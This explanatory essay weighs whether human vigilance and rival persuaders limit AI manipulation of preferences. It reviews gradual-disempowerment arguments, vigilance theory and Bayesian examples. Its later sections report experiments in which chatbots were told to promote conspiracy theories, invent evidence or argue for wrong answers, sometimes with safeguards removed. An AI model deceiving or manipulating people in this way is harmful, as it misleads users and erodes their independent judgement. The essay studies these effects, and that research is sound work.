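# Do Human Vigilance and Competing Persuaders Limit AI Manipulation of Preferences?

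## What is the argument that vigilance and competition will limit AI manipulation?

AI manipulation of preferences is the use of AI systems to change what people want by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Some researchers think AI systems could shape the public's wants so thoroughly that elections and markets stop restraining governments and firms. Sceptics reply that people weigh what others tell them, and that rival parties, firms and AI systems push people in different directions, so their influence largely cancels out.

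### Why independent preferences matter

Voters can correct a government by removing it when they dislike its record, and buyers can correct a firm by going elsewhere when they dislike its product. Both mechanisms require people's preferences to come at least partly from sources other than the institution they are judging, such as their own experience, their families or a rival. Suppose a firm's product gets worse, and the firm can get customers to like the worse version for less than it would cost to fix it. Sales hold up, but they are no longer evidence of whether the firm serves its customers by any standard except the one it gave them.

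This independence has never been complete, since governments run schools and firms advertise. The worry is how much of it would survive cheap and capable AI persuasion.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the main statement of the worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By "gradual disempowerment" they mean a loss of human influence through small advances in AI rather than a sudden takeover by a machine. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken the implicit control people have because institutions need them to function. A state that no longer lives off its citizens' work has less reason to heed them, and AI may also give that state more influence over what they think and want. Vigilance and competition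 address only this influence, so even if both worked perfectly, a state that did not need its citizens could still ignore their independent preferences.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a small model for the part of the argument about preferences. A governing elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can shift public support, but the cost rises at an increasing rate with the size of the shift. Enacting the policy is worth H to the elite. In the model's final period, the elite raises support to one half if the shortfall is smaller than Δ, the shift whose cost equals H. If the shortfall is larger, the elite leaves opinion alone and the policy is not enacted.

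To illustrate the effect of cheaper persuasion with made-up numbers, suppose a shift of size x costs kx² and H is 1, so that Δ = √(1/k). When k is 100, the elite can close a gap of 10 percentage points, so it wins from any starting support above 40%. If AI cuts k to 25, it wins from anything above 30%. Once k falls below 4, it wins even if nobody initially supported the policy. The majority rule still applies at that point, but it no longer constrains the elite, and public preferences have become, in Kunievsky's words, "something closer to a choice variable for elites".

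The calculation assumes that AI makes people much cheaper to persuade and that no rival pushes back, both of which sceptics deny. Kunievsky later adds a rival elite and finds that cheaper persuasion can then either raise or lower polarization.

### The sceptical reply

The sceptics' case comes from several authors who stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People discount messages from sources that they do not know, or that have an interest in being believed.
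2. Persuaders have opposed aims.
3. Persuasive tools, including AI, are available to all sides.
4. So the net change in people's preferences stays small.

The case for discounting the risk of AI manipulation owes most to Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that people have mechanisms of "open vigilance" (formerly "epistemic vigilance") for judging whether to believe a speaker and a message. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, apply the idea to AI and elections. They argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a crisp video from a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to have authenticated it. AI can improve a video's quality, but it can do little to make people trust whoever posts it.

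Opposed aims might protect a listener in two ways. Rivals may push equally hard in opposite directions, which leaves her where she started, or they may expose one another's falsehoods, which leaves her better informed. Mercier mostly has the second in mind. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he pointed to the history of American newspapers. Where a place has only one paper, nobody calls out its errors, but where there are several, it is hard for any of them to get away with printing something really false. Simon and Altay likewise expect that most news sources would not survive if competitors caught them using AI to mislead. Neither mechanism does much to counter aims that rivals share, such as the interest competing carmakers have in making people want cars.

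Mercier asks why more engaging AI writing would favour "the bad guys rather than the good guys", given that honest journalists can use it too. Simon and Altay observe that political actors have traditionally adapted to one another's innovations, though they allow that the better-funded side may gain for a while. Even by these sceptics' accounts, equal access may not benefit both sides equally. Mercier grants that a propagandist will happily let a chatbot write articles while a respectable newspaper will not, so the propagandist may save more. Simon and Altay assume that cheap, high-quality content helps producers of misinformation proportionally more than it helps reliable publishers. The sceptics answer that the supply of content was never what limited propaganda.

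In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that generative AI lowers the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of distributing it, which is the real bottleneck for influence operations. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier had already called fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown".

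Jones and Bergen (2024) give the clearest statement of the idea that opposing AI efforts would offset each other, though they present it only as a possibility. Their paper, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reviews research on persuasion by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They suggest that LLMs might matter little if they are no better than the most persuasive human messages, or if the effects of content "produced for both sides of an argument simply cancel out". They say the size of the eventual impact is unclear.

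Since then, newer work has challenged the claim that people are hard to persuade. In 2025, Scientific American reported on two papers, in *Nature* and *Science*, in which chatbots shifted people's political attitudes. David Rand, a senior author of both, said the findings challenged the prevailing view that political minds are very hard to change. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to win. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to a broader essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists persuasion among the subjects on which their predictions have failed or soon will.

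Sceptics have changed their argument in response. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems persuade well in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder, and that the scarcity of attention will limit what these systems can do for the foreseeable future. That seems right for a campaign trying to reach strangers, but less obviously right for an AI system that people already choose to consult, since it has their attention before politics comes up. Simon and Altay had replied to this objection in 2025 that no AI company had announced plans to let political actors deliver targeted messages through its chatbot, and that most users would probably dislike it. The first point depends on company policy, which companies can change.

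### Two safeguards that work separately

Vigilance and competition often appear together in these arguments, but neither needs the other.

Vigilance can hold where competition is weak. Mercier's example is Germany in the Second World War, where the regime knew that it could no longer get Germans to believe its propaganda and tried to discredit the BBC instead. The example is only suggestive, because the regime's monopoly on information was incomplete. The regime had reason to discredit the BBC only because Germans could hear it.

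Competition could protect even people who have no vigilance. A listener who moves 10 points on a scale towards whoever speaks to her would end up roughly where she began if two opposed campaigns reached her equally often. If one reached her six times and the other three, she would end up 30 points closer to the first campaign's position. Her protection depends entirely on how evenly the campaigns reach her, whereas a vigilant listener could dismiss all nine messages.

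On this argument, either vigilance or competition is enough to limit manipulation in a given case, so anyone who expects manipulation to succeed there must explain why both fail.

### Beliefs and preferences, persuasion and manipulation

A belief can be true or false, and a listener can at least try to check a claim about it. A preference is what someone wants or values. A buyer can look up the claim "This car uses five litres per hundred kilometres", but years of images linking large cars with success may leave the buyer wanting one without anyone making a claim the buyer could check. Kunievsky similarly distinguishes between supplying information, rewarding compliance, and forming preferences directly through schooling and the teaching of values.

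Beliefs and preferences interact. A voter who wants lower taxes may favour a candidate she believes will cut them, then drop the candidate on learning otherwise, while still wanting lower taxes. An experiment that records a change in "candidate preference" may therefore have measured only a change in belief. Beliefs can also change with little effect on preferences. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably correct misperceptions but barely affect feelings about candidates or voting intentions. They take this as a sign of how hard people are to persuade. It also suggests that political preferences do not depend mainly on checking facts, so it is risky to assume that evidence about vigilance over beliefs applies to what people want.

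Persuasion and manipulation also need to be distinguished, and researchers do this differently. Simon reserves "persuasion" for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" more broadly, to cover both rational persuasion, which appeals openly to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. In their usage, deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. The broader usage suits the experiments better, because an AI system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix methods. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. They give the example of selectively chosen facts, which can mislead even when every sentence is true.

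The worry about elections and markets also applies to influence that isn't manipulation in the strict sense. A government that supplied most of what its citizens heard could change their preferences a lot with true statements and arguments that seemed honest.

### How studies report the size of an effect

Whether the net change "stays small" depends on how one measures it. In a typical experiment, some participants talk to an AI system, and researchers compare their average support for something, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group. The difference is the effect in points. Simon reports an effect of about 10 points from what is probably the largest public study of this kind, with more than 42,000 participants in the UK, and likens it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm.

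Researchers may instead report the percentage-point change in the share of people on one side of a cutoff, such as those above 50. Or they may divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare studies that use different scales.

Suppose ten voters' support for a policy stands at 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. The average is 45 and the SD is about 24.5. A conversation that moves everyone up by 10 points has an effect of 10 ÷ 24.5, or about 0.4 SD. The share of voters above 50 rises by 20 percentage points, from four voters to six. In a polarized group, with five voters at 10 and five at 90, the same 10-point shift is 0.25 SD, and the number above 50 does not change.

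Relative percentages also cause confusion. Simon reports that conversations in the UK study were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages, depending on the model. If a conversation moves people 10 points, a static message moves them about 7, a difference of about 3 points. Simon and Altay also warn that studies that ask people to rate how persuasive a message seems find much larger effects than studies that measure whether attitudes moved.

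An average effect of zero can also hide changes in individual voters' preferences. If one AI system raises five voters' support for a candidate by 10 points and its rival lowers five others' support by 10, the average effect is zero and the election result may well stay the same, but the persuaders have still changed every voter's preferences.

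## How do people check what they are told?

Mercier's case that people resist manipulation builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), a paper he published with Sperber, Clément and four others a decade before his book. They claim that humans have a suite of cognitive mechanisms for handling the risk that other people will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. They offer the idea partly as a programme for research, and they call several of their assumptions "rather speculative".

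### Why listening has to pay

The argument starts from evolution. Other people know things we don't, and they are wrong about as often as we are, so relying on their competence is usually beneficial. Their interests are the bigger problem, because a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth.

*An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (Sperber, 2001) argues that people must be able to judge fairly well whom and what to believe, because otherwise communication would have collapsed. If listeners lost on average by listening, natural selection would favour those who ignored other people. Once nobody listened, speakers would gain nothing by talking.

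Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gains 1 unit by acting on a true message and loses 3 by acting on a false one, and that 70% of messages are true. Someone who believes everything loses 0.2 units per message on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), while someone who spots and ignores half the falsehoods gains 0.25. But if 95% of messages are true, someone who believes everything gains 0.8, and the argument no longer shows that anyone needs to be vigilant. The argument therefore depends heavily on how honest speakers would be if nobody checked, and its most serious critic attacks it on this point.

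Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to collide with them but also monitor where everyone is heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

### What listeners check

A listener can start by judging whether the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning they have true information on the subject, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both vary with the topic and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints but a less reliable one when she is selling a print herself.

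Judging every speaker afresh on every topic takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, sometimes formed from very little evidence. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov asked people to rate the trustworthiness of faces in photographs shown for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings that people gave with no time limit. The impressions are evidently quick and stable, but the experiment didn't test whether they are correct.

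Some of these abilities appear early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. By about four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

A listener can also check the message against what she already believes. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so comparing the sentence with them takes little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. Which belief you drop depends on how much you trust Lucy and how sure you were about Gil. The check covers only the few beliefs that came to mind, so it won't catch a falsehood that fits them. It also works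 only on claims, and much advertising contains none.

Finally, a speaker who expects disbelief can offer reasons, and the listener can evaluate them. If Andy doubts that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, Barbara may do better to point out that Steve keeps visiting New York than to insist, because Andy can judge for himself what the visits suggest. Sperber and Mercier think reasoning exists mainly for this kind of exchange. That would explain why people look mostly for arguments on their own side. This habit makes people reason poorly alone, but it can work well when people who disagree, and who want the right answer, criticize each other's arguments.

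Speakers can also use arguments to persuade people who distrust them. Andy can see that Barbara's conclusion follows from her premises without trusting her, though he still has to trust her about the premises unless he can confirm them himself.

### Open vigilance

Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance" because the mechanisms help people accept good messages as well as reject bad ones. A creature that couldn't tell good messages from bad would be safest believing nobody. On this view, our ancestors became more open and more vigilant together. Mercier told Upworthy Science (*In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*) that it is much harder to get apes than humans to do something they don't want to do. He added that wrongly distrusting someone also has a downside, since you lose whatever you could have learned from them.

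Mercier also claims that people today err more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. His examples include the reality of climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he said the main modern problem is that "we don't accept enough new information".

In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) note that people in experiments often make too little use of helpful information from others. In their own experiment, people were less influenced by what others said when a competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice. Some of the underuse may therefore be caution that makes sense in everyday life, where advisers often have something to gain.

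Rejecting good messages and accepting bad ones are hard to count as separate errors, though, since someone who refuses a vaccine because of a rumour has done both. Mercier argues that false beliefs spread mostly because they fit people's intuitions, not because skilled persuaders push them, and that people often profess the strangest ones without really holding them. Even if this is right, a persuader who appeals to people's intuitions could still have considerable influence.

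Mercier accepts that the mechanisms can fail. His book opens with a story about giving twenty euros to a man who said he was a doctor who had lost his wallet. The man had handed over a business card with a secretary's number on it, which is the kind of thing a vigilant person looks for, but both the card and his story were fake.

### How much should an interested speaker's word count?

Under Bayes' rule, how far a message should shift a listener's belief in a claim depends on how likely the message would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

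Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a product is good. An honest reviewer praises 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. After hearing praise from this reviewer, the buyer should believe the product is good with probability

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

A paid seller praises everything. Praise is then equally likely whether the product is good or bad, and the buyer should stay at 0.5.

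Usually the buyer doesn't know which of the two is speaking. If she thinks each is equally likely, she expects a good product to earn praise with probability 0.95 (the average of 0.9 and 1) and a bad one with probability 0.6. After hearing praise, her belief that the product is good rises to 0.95 / 1.55, or about 0.61. Her uncertainty about the speaker gives the paid seller some influence and reduces the honest reviewer's by about two thirds.

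The praise should also make the buyer more suspicious of the speaker. Paid sellers praise more often, so the probability that this one is paid rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues model children as making both inferences at once, learning about the world while working out who is trying to help them. Only an honest reviewer ever criticises, so criticism would count in full and the buyer's belief would drop to 0.11.

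Persuaders often don't need to lie, because they can choose which truths to tell. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a listener who asks what this speaker would have chosen to say in different circumstances. To see why that helps, suppose a seller has three customer reviews and shows the buyer the best one. Each review of a good product has a 60% chance of being glowing, 30% of being mildly favourable and 10% of being bad. For a bad product, the chances are 20%, 20% and 60%. The buyer again starts with a probability of 0.5 that the product is good.

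| What the buyer sees | Belief after a random review | Belief after the seller's best of three |
|---|---|---|
| A glowing review | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| A mildly favourable review | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The glowing review still helps the seller, but less than it would if it had been picked at random. The mild review backfires, because a seller with a good product would nearly always have a better one to show. A credulous buyer uses the middle column whether the review was picked at random or by the seller, while a vigilant buyer uses the right-hand column when the seller picks it.

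Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, used a computer model to compare credulous and vigilant listeners. They motivate the model with the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners learned quickly from helpful speakers, but persuasive speakers easily misled them. Vigilant listeners took longer to learn, but they got closer to the truth even when a speaker cared only about persuading them. Real people may do much worse than these simulated listeners.

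### Do people really discount this way?

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) applied similar reasoning to advice in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. In the version of the model they later tested, the adviser weights the listener's reward by λ and her own by 1 − λ, so λ is 0 for a purely selfish adviser and 1 for a purely altruistic one.

Suppose one credit card is worth 10 to you, and another is worth nothing to you but pays your adviser a bonus of 20. A friend with λ = 0.8 values the good card at 8 and the bad one at 4, so she recommends the good one. A stranger with λ = 0.1 values them at 1 and 18, so he recommends the bad one. If the bonus rises to 100, the friend values the bad card at 20 and recommends it too.

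*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (Oktar and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in two preregistered online experiments with Americans. In the first, 626 people read about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner who stood to receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice than others.

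Participants trusted a recommendation less as the adviser's bonus grew, and more when the adviser was close to them. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in all three scenarios. The support for the model is weaker than these correlations suggest, because simply subtracting the size of the bonus from the adviser's benevolence explained as much of the variation in individual answers as the full model did, about 32%.

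The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the model and the rule of thumb by having the adviser and listener gain together. In the credit card story, for example, they split the bonus equally. A bigger bonus increased trust, as the model predicts, whereas the rule of thumb still predicts a decrease. In each of the three scenarios, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average ratings, while the rule's correlation was negative.

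So people can consider whether a speaker's gain comes at their expense, rather than simply distrusting anyone who stands to gain. But the experiments made this easy. The researchers stated the adviser's incentives outright, and the decisions were hypothetical. In the second study, they also explained the shared rewards beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them. The results are good evidence that people use information about a speaker's interests once they have it, but they provide little evidence about whether people would find it themselves.

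People also seem to struggle with speakers who set out to mislead them. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess a rectangle's size and position using clues from providers with different intentions. They report limitations in how people reasoned about random and deliberately misleading clues.

### Do people believe first and check later?

Psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with further effort. They told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted participants during the signal. In a later test, the distraction led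 participants to remember false statements as true, as automatic acceptance would predict.

If belief works this way, a persuader could get past vigilance by keeping the audience busy. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was and could conclude nothing from learning that it was not a star. They cite experiments by Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Todorov, which used a similar design but with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father." Participants did not automatically accept these statements.

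Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reran the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and true statements for false more often when they were implausible. People who miss the signal marking a statement as true or false seem to fall back on what they would have guessed anyway.

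One recent defence of Gilbert's view, *Belief*, argues that what people accept while distracted behaves like genuine belief, because they go on to use it as a premise in other inferences. The replies to Gilbert seriously weaken the claim that acceptance is always automatic. But they give less reason to expect vigilance from people who are distracted or see nothing at stake, since Sperber and colleagues themselves expect it to be minimal when a message doesn't seem to matter.

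People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported it in 1977, and Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that it can occur even when a statement contradicts something people know. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

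A defender of vigilance can say that the effect is usually a fraction of a point on a rating scale, and that many of the experiments use trivia that nobody has a reason to check. Familiarity may also be a reasonable cue where most of what people hear is true. How much repetition should raise belief depends on whether the repetitions are independent. In the product example, praise from two honest reviewers who each tried the product would raise the buyer's belief to 0.95. If the second reviewer was only repeating the first, the buyer's belief should stay at 0.82.

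Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may notice this sort of overlap when it is obvious in conversation but miss it when a claim spreads through a whole population. They call vigilance at that scale "short-sighted". I think this concession is more worrying than anything in the Hopi experiments, because mass persuasion works at the same scale.

### Are speakers mostly honest anyway?

People are bad at spotting lies. Their average accuracy in experiments is about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people ordinarily assume others are honest without considering the alternative, and become suspicious only when something prompts them. This default usually works because most people tell the truth most of the time. A listener who believed everybody would be right 95% of the time if 95% of statements were honest, but only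 half the time in a laboratory where half the speakers lie.

Levine attributes the four points above chance to a few very bad liars whom almost everyone catches. He compares lie detection to a true-or-false test on which students average 55 out of 100. Each student may know a tenth of the material and guess the rest, or ten questions may be so easy that everybody gets them right and guesses the other ninety. The second explanation fits the finding that neither training nor police experience improves lie detection much.

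Sperber and colleagues accept that lies are hard to detect from a speaker's behaviour. They think the way people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation matters more. A buyer can discount a salesman's praise without seeing anything odd in his face. Experiments by Oktar and colleagues support this view, at least where the speaker's interests are plain.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony* (2013), is less convinced. He points out that the children in the experiments already knew, or could easily tell, that an informant was unreliable. The results show that children distrust people they know to be liars, which is much easier than working out who is lying.

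Michaelian also challenges the evolutionary argument. Liars risk a bad reputation, may feel guilty, and have to invent a coherent story while suppressing the truth. If these deterrents keep lying rare, people can benefit from believing others by default, as in the earlier example where 95% of messages were true. They then need only an occasional deliberate check when something seems wrong. On this account, communication survives mainly because speakers are honest, and vigilance contributes only a little.

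Sperber's reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), argues instead that speakers are honest largely because listeners would otherwise catch them or stop believing them. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) develops a similar hypothesis, that people evolved a preference for honesty because it convinced vigilant partners that they were worth cooperating with. If so, lies are rare partly because people check, and their rarity doesn't show that checking is unimportant.

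Part of this dispute is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only detection at the time of speaking, and treats finding out later, from physical evidence or other people, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But liars get bad reputations because people find out later, and if that counts as vigilance, the two accounts are fairly close.

They still differ on what to expect from an unfamiliar kind of speaker. If people are honest mainly because lying is hard and unpleasant for them, a speaker without those deterrents, as an AI system might be, could exploit people's default of believing what they are told. Michaelian himself suggests that a strong bias towards belief may have suited life in small groups, where people could find out about lies afterwards, but may no longer suit a world of one-off dealings with strangers.

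### What vigilance needs to work with

Listeners need to know the speaker's interests. A buyer who mistakes the paid seller for an honest reviewer will arrive at an estimate of 0.82 even if her reasoning is sound. Disclosure can help. Oktar and colleagues cite research in which patients who learned of drug companies' payments to doctors grew more sceptical of medical advice.

A buyer who doesn't know a reviewer's interests can partly make up for this by looking at the reviewer's track record. Suppose she starts with even odds that a reviewer is honest, and the reviewer then praises five different products in a row. If half of all products are good, an honest reviewer would praise 55% of them, and would praise five in a row only about 5% of the time, while a paid seller would always praise all five. The probability that the reviewer is honest therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, so praise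 for a sixth product raises the buyer's belief that it is good only from 0.5 to 0.51. She can work this out without testing any of the products, but she has to know that the same person wrote all the reviews. A seller who uses a new name each time has no record to examine.

When people can't observe someone's record themselves, they rely on reputation. Sperber and colleagues think people often accept a reputation merely because others do. Professional certification, cross-examination in court and peer review in science can do some of the checking for people, if those institutions are competent and honest.

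Listeners also need to know something about the subject. A buyer who knows enough about the market to give a product a 10% chance of being good will raise that estimate only to 15% after praise from a reviewer who is equally likely to be honest or paid. A buyer who knows nothing about the market has no basis for doubting the praise. Mistaken beliefs can also lead people to discount true messages. A patient who wrongly gives a safe vaccine a 10% chance of being safe, and who suspects that her doctor may be paid by a drug company, could reasonably raise her estimate only to 15% after an accurate reassurance.

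## Does vigilance still work when the speaker is an AI system?

People who consult a chatbot often lack the information they need to be vigilant. They may not know the subject, and they usually can't see whose interests the answer serves. But they can still judge the arguments. If they do this well, an AI system should persuade them more when it argues for something true, because true claims usually have better evidence.

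### Can people tell when an AI system is arguing for something false?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a chatbot, usually for five to ten minutes, and rated their confidence again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, at random, to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they let it invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate.

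An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so a chatbot arguing for one was nearly always misleading people. The table shows how far average belief moved in the direction the chatbot argued, and how many of its checkable claims were false when it argued for a theory.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
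| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, as released | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Chatbots were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Both versions of GPT-4o moved people about equally far toward the truth and away from it, and the newer models differed in which direction worked better. Making more false claims didn't obviously make a chatbot less persuasive either, since Grok made them twice as often as Claude and had nearly the same effect.

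These chatbots were like the paid seller in the earlier example, who praises every product. A coin flip decided which side the chatbot argued, so a listener who knew this would have learned nothing from which side it took. The participants didn't know, and in the first experiment they rated the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

But all of them started out undecided, and someone who is sure that the moon landings happened would probably be harder to persuade otherwise. Large changes in belief were also more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of participants when the chatbot argued against a theory, and for 7% when it argued in favour.

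People did not trust AI less after a chatbot misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the chatbot had argued towards a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among the other participants. People also thought that the misleading chatbot made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed more agreeable because people had picked theories they half believed, which a debunking chatbot had to contradict. The difference in trust was small, and the researchers reported slightly higher trust after debunking when they pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions.

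People did change their minds again when they learned of the deception. Right after the conversation, participants read that the chatbot might have lied to them, and a second chatbot with the full transcript rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The correction was close to ideal because it was immediate, complete, and reached every participant. Outside the experiment, someone trying to correct a false claim from a private conversation would first have to find out that the chatbot had made it.

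People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post them. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini had no clear effect.

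Costello and colleagues think people may take more care when a falsehood could hurt their reputation. If so, vigilant audiences protect public discussion even when individuals have been fooled. They would offer less protection for private choices, such as a vote in a secret ballot.

### What happens when the AI system has to be accurate?

In another experiment, the researchers told the released version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but its effect when arguing in favour fell to 4.6 points.

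Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory but did not really do so. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began laying out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did promote the theory, it kept about 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie, even though only about 6% of its claims in favour of the theories were now false.

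A chatbot can mislead people with mostly true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as a seller does by showing a buyer only the best of three reviews. Checking each claim won't protect the listener. They need to ask what the chatbot has left out, which is hard to do on an unfamiliar subject.

GPT-5.2 behaved as though it already had the accuracy instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. This is encouraging, but the protection came from how OpenAI built the model. The listeners contributed little, since similar people believed the three other models in the same experiment.

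### Do people learn from an AI system's mistakes?

A listener who can't spot a bad argument may still notice that the speaker keeps being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. Some answered alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

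People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78% and lowering it to 62%.

Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when it was deceptive and raised it by 12 points when it was honest. But more answers would have been right than wrong without Claude, so deceptive Claude had more answers to change. On net, honest Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and deceptive Claude turned about 22% of the otherwise right answers wrong. People seem to have resisted false arguments better than true ones here, probably because they often knew something about the question.

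Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, while the humans' success rate stayed flat. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude was deceptive. The share of people who followed it on those questions fell by about 1.6 points per question, which implies a drop from roughly 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. Human persuaders averaged 35% when they were deceptive. Claude's success showed no clear decline when it argued for the right answer. A follow-up test of another model, DeepSeek v3, found the same pattern.

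Participants seem to have become warier of Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. After a participant had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they went along with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. Vigilance predicts the drop for Claude. If AI persuasion simply stopped people from being vigilant, Claude's record would make no difference, and if people had merely grown bored with Claude, they should have started ignoring its good advice too.

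The analysis was exploratory, and some of the drop may reflect the kind of person who resists. More importantly, these people caught Claude because they already knew an answer and because it misled them on about half the questions. Users would have much less to notice if an AI system misled them once in a hundred answers, on subjects they knew nothing about.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn when nobody tells them the right answer. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

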